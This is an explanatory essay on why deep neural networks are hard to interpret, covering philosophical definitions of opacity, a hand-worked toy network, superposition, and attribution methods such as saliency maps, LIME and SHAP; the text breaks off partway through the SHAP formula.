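# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain, and whether brain-inspired models would be easier

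## What does it mean to call a deep neural network opaque?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure uses examples to set the numbers inside the network, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Large networks have billions of these numbers. Deep neural networks sort images, translate text, screen medical scans and generate chatbot replies. Their design is loosely based on nerve cells, so people often call their parts "neurons".

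The people who build a deep neural network usually cannot say why it gave a particular output. Researchers call this opacity, and the popular name for an opaque system is a "black box". Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes such a network as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can read the weight of every connection. But in general nobody can translate those weights into an account of how the parts contribute to the output.

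This is stranger than the usual gaps in scientific knowledge. A physicist describes a material thing with a mathematical model, and the model may be wrong. But a neural network consists only of mathematics and code, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, so a mismatch between model and object cannot explain why it is hard to understand. People may understand these networks only when they understand brains, which solve many of the same problems. Or machines may work best with methods that brains do not use, in which case knowing more about brains might not help much. Either possibility is hard to judge without a clear idea of what a network does and what is missing when someone calls it opaque.

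### A small network, worked by hand

A network is built from units, each of which takes in several numbers and puts out one. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. ReLU is a nonlinearity, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without some nonlinearity, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums. Each layer of units takes in the activations of the layer before it, and "deep" means that there are several layers between the input and the output. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. They stay the same once training ends, while the activations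 change with every input.

Take a toy network that scores a patch of a medical scan for tumours. A real system would take in thousands of pixel values. This one takes in two numbers, the brightness of the patch, $x_1$, and the raggedness of its edge, $x_2$. It has two hidden units (units between input and output) and, to keep the sums short, no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.2x_1 - 0.8x_2)$$
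$$\hat{y} = 0.5h_1 + 0.9h_2$$

The output $\hat{y}$ is the score, where 1 stands for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. For a patch with brightness 1 and raggedness 0.5, the total for $h_1$ is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The total for $h_2$ is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a radiologist has marked this patch as a tumour, the right answer $y$ is 1, and the score is 0.6 too low.

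Training reduces such errors. It needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is, and half the squared error will do: $L = \frac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$, which here comes to 0.18. The aim, in Duede's notation, is a network $\hat{f}$ with a low expected loss over the distribution of training examples,

$$R(\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\hat{f}(X), Y)\right]$$

where $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the right answers. Gradient descent pursues that aim in small steps. For every weight $w$, the procedure works out how the loss would change if $w$ rose slightly, and then moves $w$ the other way:

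$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is an efficient way to get all the derivatives at once: it starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. For the weight of 0.6 that joins brightness to $h_1$, the chain has four links:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (\hat{y}-y)\times 0.5\times 1\times x_1 = -0.6\times 0.5\times 1\times 1 = -0.3$$

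Here −0.6 is the error, 0.5 is the weight through which $h_1$ reaches the score, the next factor is the slope of ReLU for a positive total, and the last is the brightness. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.63. The same calculation raises the weight of 0.4 to 0.415 and the output weight of 0.5 to 0.548. The weights into and out of $h_2$ do not change, because that unit output zero. With the new weights, the same patch gets a score of 0.459 and a loss of 0.146. Real training repeats this over many examples, usually a small batch at a time.

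The toy network is not opaque, because two sentences describe its whole behaviour before the training step (for inputs that are never negative). If the brightness is at most four times the raggedness, the score is $0.3x_1 + 0.2x_2$, so brightness and a ragged edge both count towards a tumour. If the brightness is more than four times the raggedness, $h_2$ switches on and the score becomes $0.48x_1 - 0.52x_2$, so a ragged edge counts *against* a tumour. A radiologist who read the second sentence could object to it at once. Nobody can produce such a description just by looking at a network with millions of weights that takes in raw pixels. Which properties of large networks cause this is a separate question.

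### Definitions of opacity

Some opacity has nothing to do with how networks work. In a 2016 paper summarised on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity and argued that people often confuse them. First, a hospital may be unable to explain a tumour label because the vendor keeps the program secret, a problem that disclosure would solve. Second, a patient may have the program but lack the technical training to read it, a problem that an expert adviser would solve. Burrell attributes the third kind, in a passage quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, to a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over a very large number of dimensions, and people, who reason on a small scale and want steps that mean something to them. Because of this mismatch, an engineer with full access and every relevant skill can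 still be unable to explain the label. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and the dispute about deep networks is mostly about the mismatch.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the most cited general definition of opacity, which was written about simulations before the boom in deep learning. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. These are roughly the steps that affect whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's own nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity is therefore a relation between a process and a knower. The scan classifier might be less opaque to its designer than to the radiologist, or it might no longer be opaque in ten years' time. Essential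 opacity would remain unless the knowers themselves changed.

Much then depends on which elements are relevant, and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. If the relevant elements of the classifier are its weights and activations, then a full explanation of the tumour label is a full trace of the arithmetic. But Humphreys gives a reason to doubt that a trace would be enough. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. A printout of a network's activations is hard to interpret for much the same reason.

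Creel raises the same worry about an earlier version of Humphreys's account, on which a process would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. Checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime, and even a reader who finished might not see how the steps work together. She also considers a proposal by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a person can go through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The toy network easily meets this standard. Creel replies that a person can follow one path from input to output without understanding the system, since a tangled program may still have one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

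Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements those rules. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and particular data. For the tumour label, a functional explanation would be a rule like the one for the toy network. A structural explanation would show how the weights implement that rule. A run explanation might be that a fault corrupted the image file on its way to the program. Creel's example is a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays corrupt the stored data by flipping single bits. A technician could have run transparency without functional transparency, for example by tracing a false alarm to the damaged file without knowing what rule the network follows.

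The sources disagree, at least in their wording, about which form of transparency deep networks lack. Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency, but allows that for smaller networks one can know how the algorithm is realised in code. Duede, who adopts her scheme, holds that they lack structural transparency as well, while Nguyen calls them "structurally transparent". Most of the disagreement disappears once one specifies which algorithm is meant, because, as Creel notes, a machine-learning system involves at least two. The first is the training procedure. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, find nothing mysterious in it and observe that students in a first course often have to write backpropagation themselves. The second is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out. Nobody can state what its multiplications and additions amount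 to, even though the code that performs them is easy to read.

Duede and Davey use a case from mathematics to separate this problem from sheer length. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem (any flat map needs at most four colours) with a program that checked 1,834 separate cases and ran for over a month. No person has checked that proof step by step, so the process is opaque by Humphreys's definition. Yet Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case the program was checking and how, because it checked each one just as they would have. If a neural network were instead trained to sort such cases into colourable and not colourable, and had never made a mistake, an observer could say which case it was handling but not how. Only the network is opaque in Creel's functional sense. That sense seems more useful than Humphreys's, because people can have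 good grounds to rely on a calculation too long for them to check, provided they know what it calculates.

The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguished inference opacity from training opacity specifically for neural networks, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies the distinction to medicine. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output $y$ for input $x$. It is *training-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. With the scan, remedying inference opacity would mean explaining, for example, that the network responds to ragged edges and that this patch of the image has one. Remedying training opacity would mean explaining which earlier scans, with which labels, pushed the weights to their current values.

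Training opacity remains even when we know the training procedure. In the toy network, we can say exactly why a weight went from 0.6 to 0.63. But when the network sees the same patch a second time, the output weight moves by 0.045 instead of 0.048, because the first step already changed the network. An example's effect on the weights therefore depends on all the examples before it. After millions of steps, we still know the rule that produced each change, but no one can reconstruct the history from the final weights.

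In Søgaard's definitions, the phrase "in general" rules out the single lucky path that bothered Creel. The phrase "upon inspection" limits the claim to what experts can tell by looking, so better instruments may still reveal how an inference-opaque network works. Humphreys's essential opacity is a much stronger claim, and evidence that a network is opaque in Søgaard's sense does not establish it.

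### What an explanation is for

How much of this a person needs depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs the reasons for that one output, in terms they can dispute. Creel cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, which on the reading she follows entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A patient could use the explanation that a label rests on a shadow in the upper corner, but not a list of weights. Hatherley and colleagues, drawing on work by Maya Krishnan, describe the worry that a clinician who cannot follow how a system reached its output cannot rationally resolve a conflict between that output and their own judgment. They add that part of the ethical problem has remedies other than explanation, and that a record of the system's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding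 its output.

An engineer who wants to fix a fault needs to know causes that hold across many inputs. Creel uses the word *artifact* for a result that the designers neither expected nor wanted, and she argues that transparency matters most where no independent check exists. Cosmologists had such a check when they ran the same model in two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. The engineer would like to know whether the scan classifier responds to tumours or to something that tends to accompany them in the training images.

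Scientists usually want understanding, but it doesn't always have to come from the network. The machinery at the Large Hadron Collider keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions it detects each second. Creel reports that some physicists called the prospect of letting deep learning make the selection "a nightmare". They wanted to be able to check why a collision was discarded. Duede replies that opacity does no harm in other parts of science, and gives an example from mathematics. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Then they measured how sensitive the loss was to each geometric input, using the same derivatives as backpropagation but for inputs instead of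 weights. Three inputs stood out, and the mathematicians used them to form a conjecture. The network's opacity didn't matter, because any justification had to come from a proof. It does matter when a network labels a tumour, because the output is itself the claim that someone acts on.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can suit its purpose and convince its audience but still misdescribe the network. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. In the toy network, "a ragged edge raises the score" is faithful for the patch above. It is wrong for a patch whose brightness is more than four times its raggedness, but a doctor would find it just as believable.

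An explanation also has to do more than predict the network's outputs. Suppose every tumour image in a hospital's collection came from one scanner, which stamps a small mark in the corner, and the network responds to that mark. If the tumours in the collection all have ragged edges, an explanation that cites ragged edges will predict all the labels correctly but be completely wrong about how the network produces them. Researchers would discover the mistake only by testing the network on images from another scanner.

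The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, thinks an explanation cannot be completely faithful and still explain. She is discussing *post hoc* explanations, which a second program constructs from a record of the network's inputs and outputs. She argues that if such an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. That seems right about complete faithfulness, but people rarely need so much. The rule $0.3x_1 + 0.2x_2$ leaves out the hidden units and covers only some patches, but it gives the exact score for those patches. With a large network, it is hard to find statements that are both short and true of the cases they cover, and to know when one has found them.

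Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on other grounds. They accept that these explanations only approximate the network's reasoning, but argue that they can still help clinicians judge when to rely on a system. They add that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgement, and people rely on them anyway. Such explanations may be enough for a doctor who has looked at the scan and formed her own view. They are not enough for an engineer looking for the mark in the corner, because she needs an explanation of what the network itself is doing.

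## Which properties of deep networks cause the opacity?

The toy network that scores scan patches has the same kinds of parts as a commercial image classifier and learns by the same rule, yet two sentences can describe everything it does. The classifier's opacity must therefore come from something that the toy network lacks or has much less of. Philosophers and engineers have blamed at least five properties, which *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines. Deep networks are *large*, with millions or billions of parameters. They are *continuous*, meaning that they compute with quantities that can take any value in a range, instead of with categories such as "red" and "blue". They are *nonlinear*, because they use functions such as ReLU. They are *instrumental*, Søgaard's term for relying on internal parameters that have no defined meaning. And their training is *incremental*,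 meaning that it updates the weights after each small batch of examples, with the batches in a particular order.

The cause of the opacity affects what engineers should try. For example, they already know how to build networks whose weights take only two values. Such networks might be transparent if continuous weights cause the opacity, but otherwise they will be as hard to understand as any others.

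### Adding one property at a time

To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that people already understand and checks whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. He points out that the reverse test, removing a property from an opaque network, fails if opacity has several causes, because the network can stay opaque even when the removed property was one of them.

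Søgaard uses two such models. A *decision tree* is a set of nested if-else questions. His example tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. *Naive Bayes* is a classifier that adds up evidence. To sort film reviews, it stores how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews, and combines these frequencies as if the words were independent. A person can train and run a small version of either model by hand, so he counts neither model as inference-opaque or training-opaque.

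Size is the first property Søgaard adds, and he concludes that it is sufficient for inference opacity, which concerns why a model gives its outputs *in general*. Many machine-learning researchers would say instead that a Naive Bayes model with a million parameters is still transparent, since one can read the parameters one at a time. If a 100-word review contains eight positive words and four negative ones, "these eight words outweigh these four" is a crude but usable explanation of the model's output. With thousands of words on each side, nobody can hold the reasons in mind, and often no short list of decisive words exists. A tree with a million nested questions has the same problem. If it is well balanced, it asks only about twenty questions about any one case, but explaining its outputs in general would mean surveying a million routes, which no one can do. Modest reductions in size will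 not help much either: engineers can sometimes prune 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy, but in a network with a million parameters that leaves 50,000.

Size alone does not cause training opacity. Each parameter in a Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic of the training set, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "good", no matter how many parameters the model has.

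Continuity does not cause the opacity. People understand small naive Bayes models, which work with probabilities, and probabilities are continuous. They also easily understand a decision tree that asks whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15, although height and age are continuous too.

Nonlinearity fails it too. The tree for cylinders and boxes is nonlinear, because neither colour nor shape counts for or against class 1 by itself, so no weighted sum of the two could do the job. Yet the rule takes one sentence. The obvious objection is that one ReLU may be easy to follow while a chain of them is not. Søgaard answers with a chain of two threshold functions:

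$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 3x+4 & \text{if } x > 30 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4f(x)+3 & \text{if } f(x) > 15 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $x$ is 15 or less, neither threshold is crossed and the result is $x$. If $x$ is above 15 but not above 30, only the second step changes it, and the result is $4x+3$. If $x$ is above 30, the first step gives $3x+4$ and the second gives $4(3x+4)+3 = 12x+19$. Unlike a real ReLU, these functions jump at their thresholds, but that does not make them easier to follow. Three lines describe the whole chain. A longer chain would be harder to follow, but Søgaard says the cause would then be its length, which is a kind of size.

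He argues against instrumentality on the grounds that science is full of compound and hidden variables. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A decision tree that uses mass is no harder to understand than one that uses volume and density separately. The toy network supports his argument, because anyone who reads the weights can see when its second hidden unit switches on, even though nobody gave that unit a meaning.

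### Why the order of training matters

How a network got its weights does not affect its inference opacity. Søgaard imagines one network that is trained on many examples and another that is never trained but happens to start with exactly the weights the first ended up with. This coincidence is very unlikely but possible. The two networks are identical, so they must be equally hard to explain.

Training opacity is a separate problem, in which the data alone cannot explain a model's weights because they can also depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which is also its output. The weight starts at zero and moves halfway towards the right answer after each example. If the model sees a tumour (1) and then healthy tissue (0), the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If it sees the same examples in the opposite order, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to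 0.5. A model that only counted would store 0.5, the share of tumours, in both cases.

Søgaard concludes that incremental training is sufficient for training opacity unless the procedure is guaranteed to reach the same result regardless of the order of the examples. The exception covers ID5R, an algorithm that builds a decision tree one example at a time but always ends with the same tree. He also holds that a network with only two parameters is training-opaque, since thousands or millions of examples may have affected each parameter and engineers usually do not record their order.

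This second result seems too strong. The one-weight model above is sensitive to order, yet two sentences explain how it got its weight. To make it opaque, one would have to add many more steps or lose the record. A record would help with a real network, but nobody could read it. Søgaard calculates that a summary of the training of a network with $n$ parameters on $m$ batches must cover at least $m \times n^2$ interactions, or $10^{18}$ for a million parameters and a million batches. So training opacity also depends on the number of steps and the number of parameters that affected one another along the way.

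Søgaard has found no small model that is inference-opaque, and he offers "no small models are inference-opaque" as a bold hypothesis. But he says he has no proof that size is the only sufficient cause, since a proof would have to rule out every other candidate. In the abstract, however, he goes further and claims that each kind of opacity stems from only one of the five properties.

### Does nonlinearity matter after all?

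A property that does not make a network opaque by itself may still do so in combination with others, and a test that adds one property at a time cannot detect this. Søgaard replies that not every deep network has all five properties, since some have no nonlinear functions and others have binary weights. He adds that some models, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of examples), have a reputation for transparency even though they are large, instrumental and incremental. But this example is awkward for him, because if a large forest really is transparent, then size is not sufficient for opacity.

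In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli gives nonlinearity a much bigger role. He calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take in all of it at once, as with a linear model that has few inputs. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too big to be fathomable, but he still calls it *intelligible*, because a person can inspect it piece by piece and only limited memory and attention keep them from grasping the whole. He considers deep networks neither fathomable nor intelligible but merely *tractable*, meaning that a computer can carry out their operations, which is true of every program. He thinks they differ in kind from a huge linear model because nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs.

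Søgaard uses a counterexample to argue that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. He adds a rule to a small Naive Bayes model that reports "confident" when its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear but easy to follow. He also argues that one can generally rewrite a deep network as a decision tree, so networks are as open to inspection as trees unless they are too large.

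The counterexample refutes the claim that only linear models are intelligible, but Zerilli does not have to make that claim. He writes that a model stays intelligible so long as it is linear, which allows for intelligible nonlinear models. His table lists random forests and boosted decision trees, both nonlinear, as intelligible. But linearity then cannot distinguish intelligible models from deep networks, so his explanation depends mostly on his point about interacting inputs.

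In a linear model, one more unit of raggedness changes the score by the same amount for every patch. In the toy network, the same increase raises the score of some patches and lowers the score of others, depending on how bright they are. In a large network, the effect of one pixel can depend on thousands of others, so no single number can describe that effect.

Duede and Davey attribute the opacity of trained networks largely to very high dimensionality and nonlinearity, together with the partly random way training sets the weights. Søgaard's argument about the untrained twin rules out the last of these as a cause of inference opacity, but two extreme cases suggest that Duede and Davey are right to combine size and nonlinearity.

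If a network has two inputs, one output, a billion weights and no nonlinear functions, a computer can multiply its layers together into one, leaving two weights and perhaps a constant. An expert could then say exactly why any input leads to its output. A billion parameters therefore make a network opaque only if it cannot be reduced to a smaller one, and the usual obstacle is nonlinearity.

The other extreme is a very small network that uses nonlinearity heavily. For inputs between 0 and 1, take the function

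$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. Its graph has two straight pieces. If its output becomes the input of a second copy, the graph has four pieces, and every further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies need only 40 ReLU units but produce 1,048,576 pieces, so a description in the style of Søgaard's three ranges would have over a million lines. Søgaard could say that a long chain is just size again, but 40 units is a tiny network by any ordinary count. And this network is easy to understand anyway: it folds the interval in half twenty times.

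The difficulty of understanding a network seems to be best judged by the length of the shortest accurate description that a person could follow. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of pieces measures this difficulty. For the worst case, Zerilli quotes the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 of many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a large network is like that, no description of it is shorter than the full interaction of its processes.

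Søgaard comes close to this view himself when he turns to remedies. He proposes to replace the network $f$ with an approximation $g$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\text{discrepancy}(g, f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(g)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much brevity counts. He compares the task to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a one-page summary must leave things out, and a half-page one must leave out more. By this standard, a network is opaque if every $g$ short enough to read gets too much of $f$ wrong. Søgaard is fairly hopeful because engineers have often successfully trained small models to imitate much larger ones. But a "small" imitation may still be far too big for a person to read.

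The debate has continued in Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025) and Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026). Beisbart asks whether Humphreys's definition accounts for what working scientists complain about when they call machine learning opaque, and finds that it does so only partly. He thinks another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Nobody has yet found quantities that describe a large network the way temperature describes Weinberg's glass of water, and it isn't clear whether such quantities exist.

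### What a network has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep learning has a distinctive kind of opacity. He distinguishes *how*-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, from *what*-opacity, which concerns what it has learned from the data. Complicated computer simulations also have *how*-opacity, but he thinks they lack *what*-opacity because their designers begin with a conception of what they are simulating, while a network picks out patterns that nobody put into it.

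His main evidence comes from particle physics. Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained deep networks, shallow networks and boosted decision trees to find signs of new particles in simulated collisions. Some inputs were close to raw detector readings, such as a particle's momentum across the beam. Others were quantities physicists calculate from these readings, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching a detector. The shallow networks and the trees did much worse without the calculated quantities. The deep networks did nearly as well without them, which suggests that they had learned something equivalent from the other inputs.

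Chang and colleagues (2018) then showed a way to find out what such a network relies on. They reweighted the data so that one quantity, such as the mass, no longer carried any information, and measured how much worse the network performed. In one version of the task, removing the mass ruined its performance. In another, the network still did somewhat better than chance until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. They did not need to look at the network's weights, and Boge takes this as evidence that what a network has learned is a separate question from how it works.

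Søgaard doubts that any of this is unique to deep networks. People also cannot explain the models produced by other learning methods, such as support vector machines, which sort examples by drawing boundaries in a high-dimensional space. The reweighting method supports his doubt because it doesn't use the model's internal workings. It would work just as well on a boosted tree, and a physicist could ask the same question about what the tree had learned.

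But Søgaard's treatment of instrumentality doesn't address a difficulty that Boge identified. Chang and colleagues could remove the mass because physicists already had the concept and a formula for it. If a network responded to a phenomenon that nobody had thought of, researchers would not know which quantity to remove. Søgaard's own example of a harmless hidden variable is also mass, which every physicist understands. An image classifier may have a unit that responds to cats' ears. Its activation depends on thousands of pixels, but people can describe it in two words because they already have the concept. A unit that combined as many pixels but matched no human concept would be much harder to explain.

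### Superposition

Deep networks often use *distributed* representations, in which a pattern across many neurons stands for each thing, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This makes it hard to label the neurons one at a time. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes an image-classifier neuron that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

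*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, proposed superposition as an explanation. In this literature, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Their activations are the coordinates of a point on a flat surface, and here they can be negative. With one feature per neuron, there is room for two features at right angles. To fit in a third, the network can space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

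$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When a feature is active, the network adds its direction to the activations. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two coordinates of the feature's direction and adds the products. The result is 1 for the feature's own direction and −0.5 for either of the other two. The −0.5 is interference, which occurs because three features share two activations. If only one feature is active, a ReLU after the readout removes the interference, as the first row of the table shows.

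| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, the readout picks out the right ones but at half their strength. With all three active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as when none are active.

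Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each of the three is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the cost is the squared error of the readouts. A network that gives a neuron each to two features and ignores the third has an average error of $p$. The shared arrangement has an average error of

$$1.5p^2(1-p) + 3p^3$$

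where the first term comes from pairs of active features and the second from all three at once. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, sharing costs about 0.00015 and ignoring the third feature costs 0.01, which is 66 times as much. If each is active half the time, sharing costs 0.56 and ignoring the third costs 0.5, so sharing is slightly worse.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer neurons than features. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had neurons, with the directions arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Most things that a picture or a sentence might contain are rare, so a large network would probably benefit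 from doing the same. It also has room for many more features, because a space with many dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which keeps the interference between any two of them small.

The table shows why the network is hard for a person to read. If the first neuron has an activation of 0.5, features 1 and 2 may be active, or features 1 and 3, or feature 1 alone at half strength, so no single label describes what the neuron represents.

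### Is superposition a separate cause?

Superposition is not sufficient for opacity by Søgaard's test, because the network above has it and a four-row table makes its behaviour clear. One could even treat superposition as a form of size. Anyone interpreting a network has to deal with its features, so a network with far more features than neurons is effectively larger than it looks.

That is partly right, but networks of the same size can differ greatly in how much a person can find out by inspecting them. Imagine two networks with a million neurons each and the same number of parameters. In one, every neuron represents one feature. In the other, every feature is spread over hundreds of neurons that also serve other features. Both are too large for anyone to take in at once. But a patient team could write a dictionary for the first by studying one neuron at a time, and would then have something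 like Zerilli's intelligible model. The team could not even begin this way on the second, because the list of weights doesn't show which directions represent features or how many there are. Superposition therefore seems to cause opacity only in combination with size, and Søgaard's test cannot find causes of that sort.

Widening a network can make it easier to read, even though it adds parameters, because features have less need to share neurons. But it does not guarantee one feature per neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, appeared in small networks even when there were plenty of neurons for all the features. The random starting weights gave some neurons a slight response to two features, and training strengthened the overlap instead of removing it. This is one reason why some researchers train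 networks to be sparse from the start and others try to separate the features after training.

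## What can explanations of single predictions tell us?

Most explanation methods in everyday use start from a single output, such as the tumour label on one patient's scan, and try to show what led to it. They avoid the work of studying a large network's insides, which researchers have to do to separate its features. These methods belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Many produce *attributions*, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

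A list of scores is easy to read, even for a network with billions of parameters. It can also mislead, and recognizing when it does requires knowing how each method computes its scores.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the simplest version as the gradient

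$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score for a label. To compute it, a program runs the network on the image and then works backwards from the score, as in backpropagation, but carries on to the pixels. Each pixel's derivative shows how the score would respond to a slight change in that pixel, and the map gives the largest derivatives the brightest colours.

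The gradient of the toy network that scores scan patches has two numbers, one for brightness and one for raggedness. At brightness 1 and raggedness 0.5, they are 0.3 and 0.2. If raggedness drops to 0.1 and brightness stays the same, they become 0.48 and −0.52, because the second hidden unit has switched on.

The gradient covers only slight changes. Once a score has levelled off, its gradient is close to zero, even if the score would collapse without the pixels in question. Researchers call this saturation. Integrated Gradients deals with it by comparing the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as an all-black image. A program turns the baseline into the image in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's total change:

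$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores of all the pixels then add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which explains a prediction without using the network's weights. For an image, LIME divides the pixels into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and runs every copy through the network. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible. Copies close to the original count most in the fit. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution. For a text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

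In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the network, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations, for example by ruling out any that use more than ten patches. Søgaard's proposal to minimise discrepancy plus size has the same two parts, but he applies it to the whole network, while LIME needs a good fit only near one input.

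Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a bad model. The model sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts outside its training set. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the model's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem. The explanation was convincing here because the researchers could check it against word counts.

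They also describe two cases in which LIME fails. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of a sepia tint, no selection of patches can express the reason. And if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it. Users can detect the second problem from a large fitting error, so they should look at that error as well as the coefficients.

### Shapley values

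In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, and called the result SHAP. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

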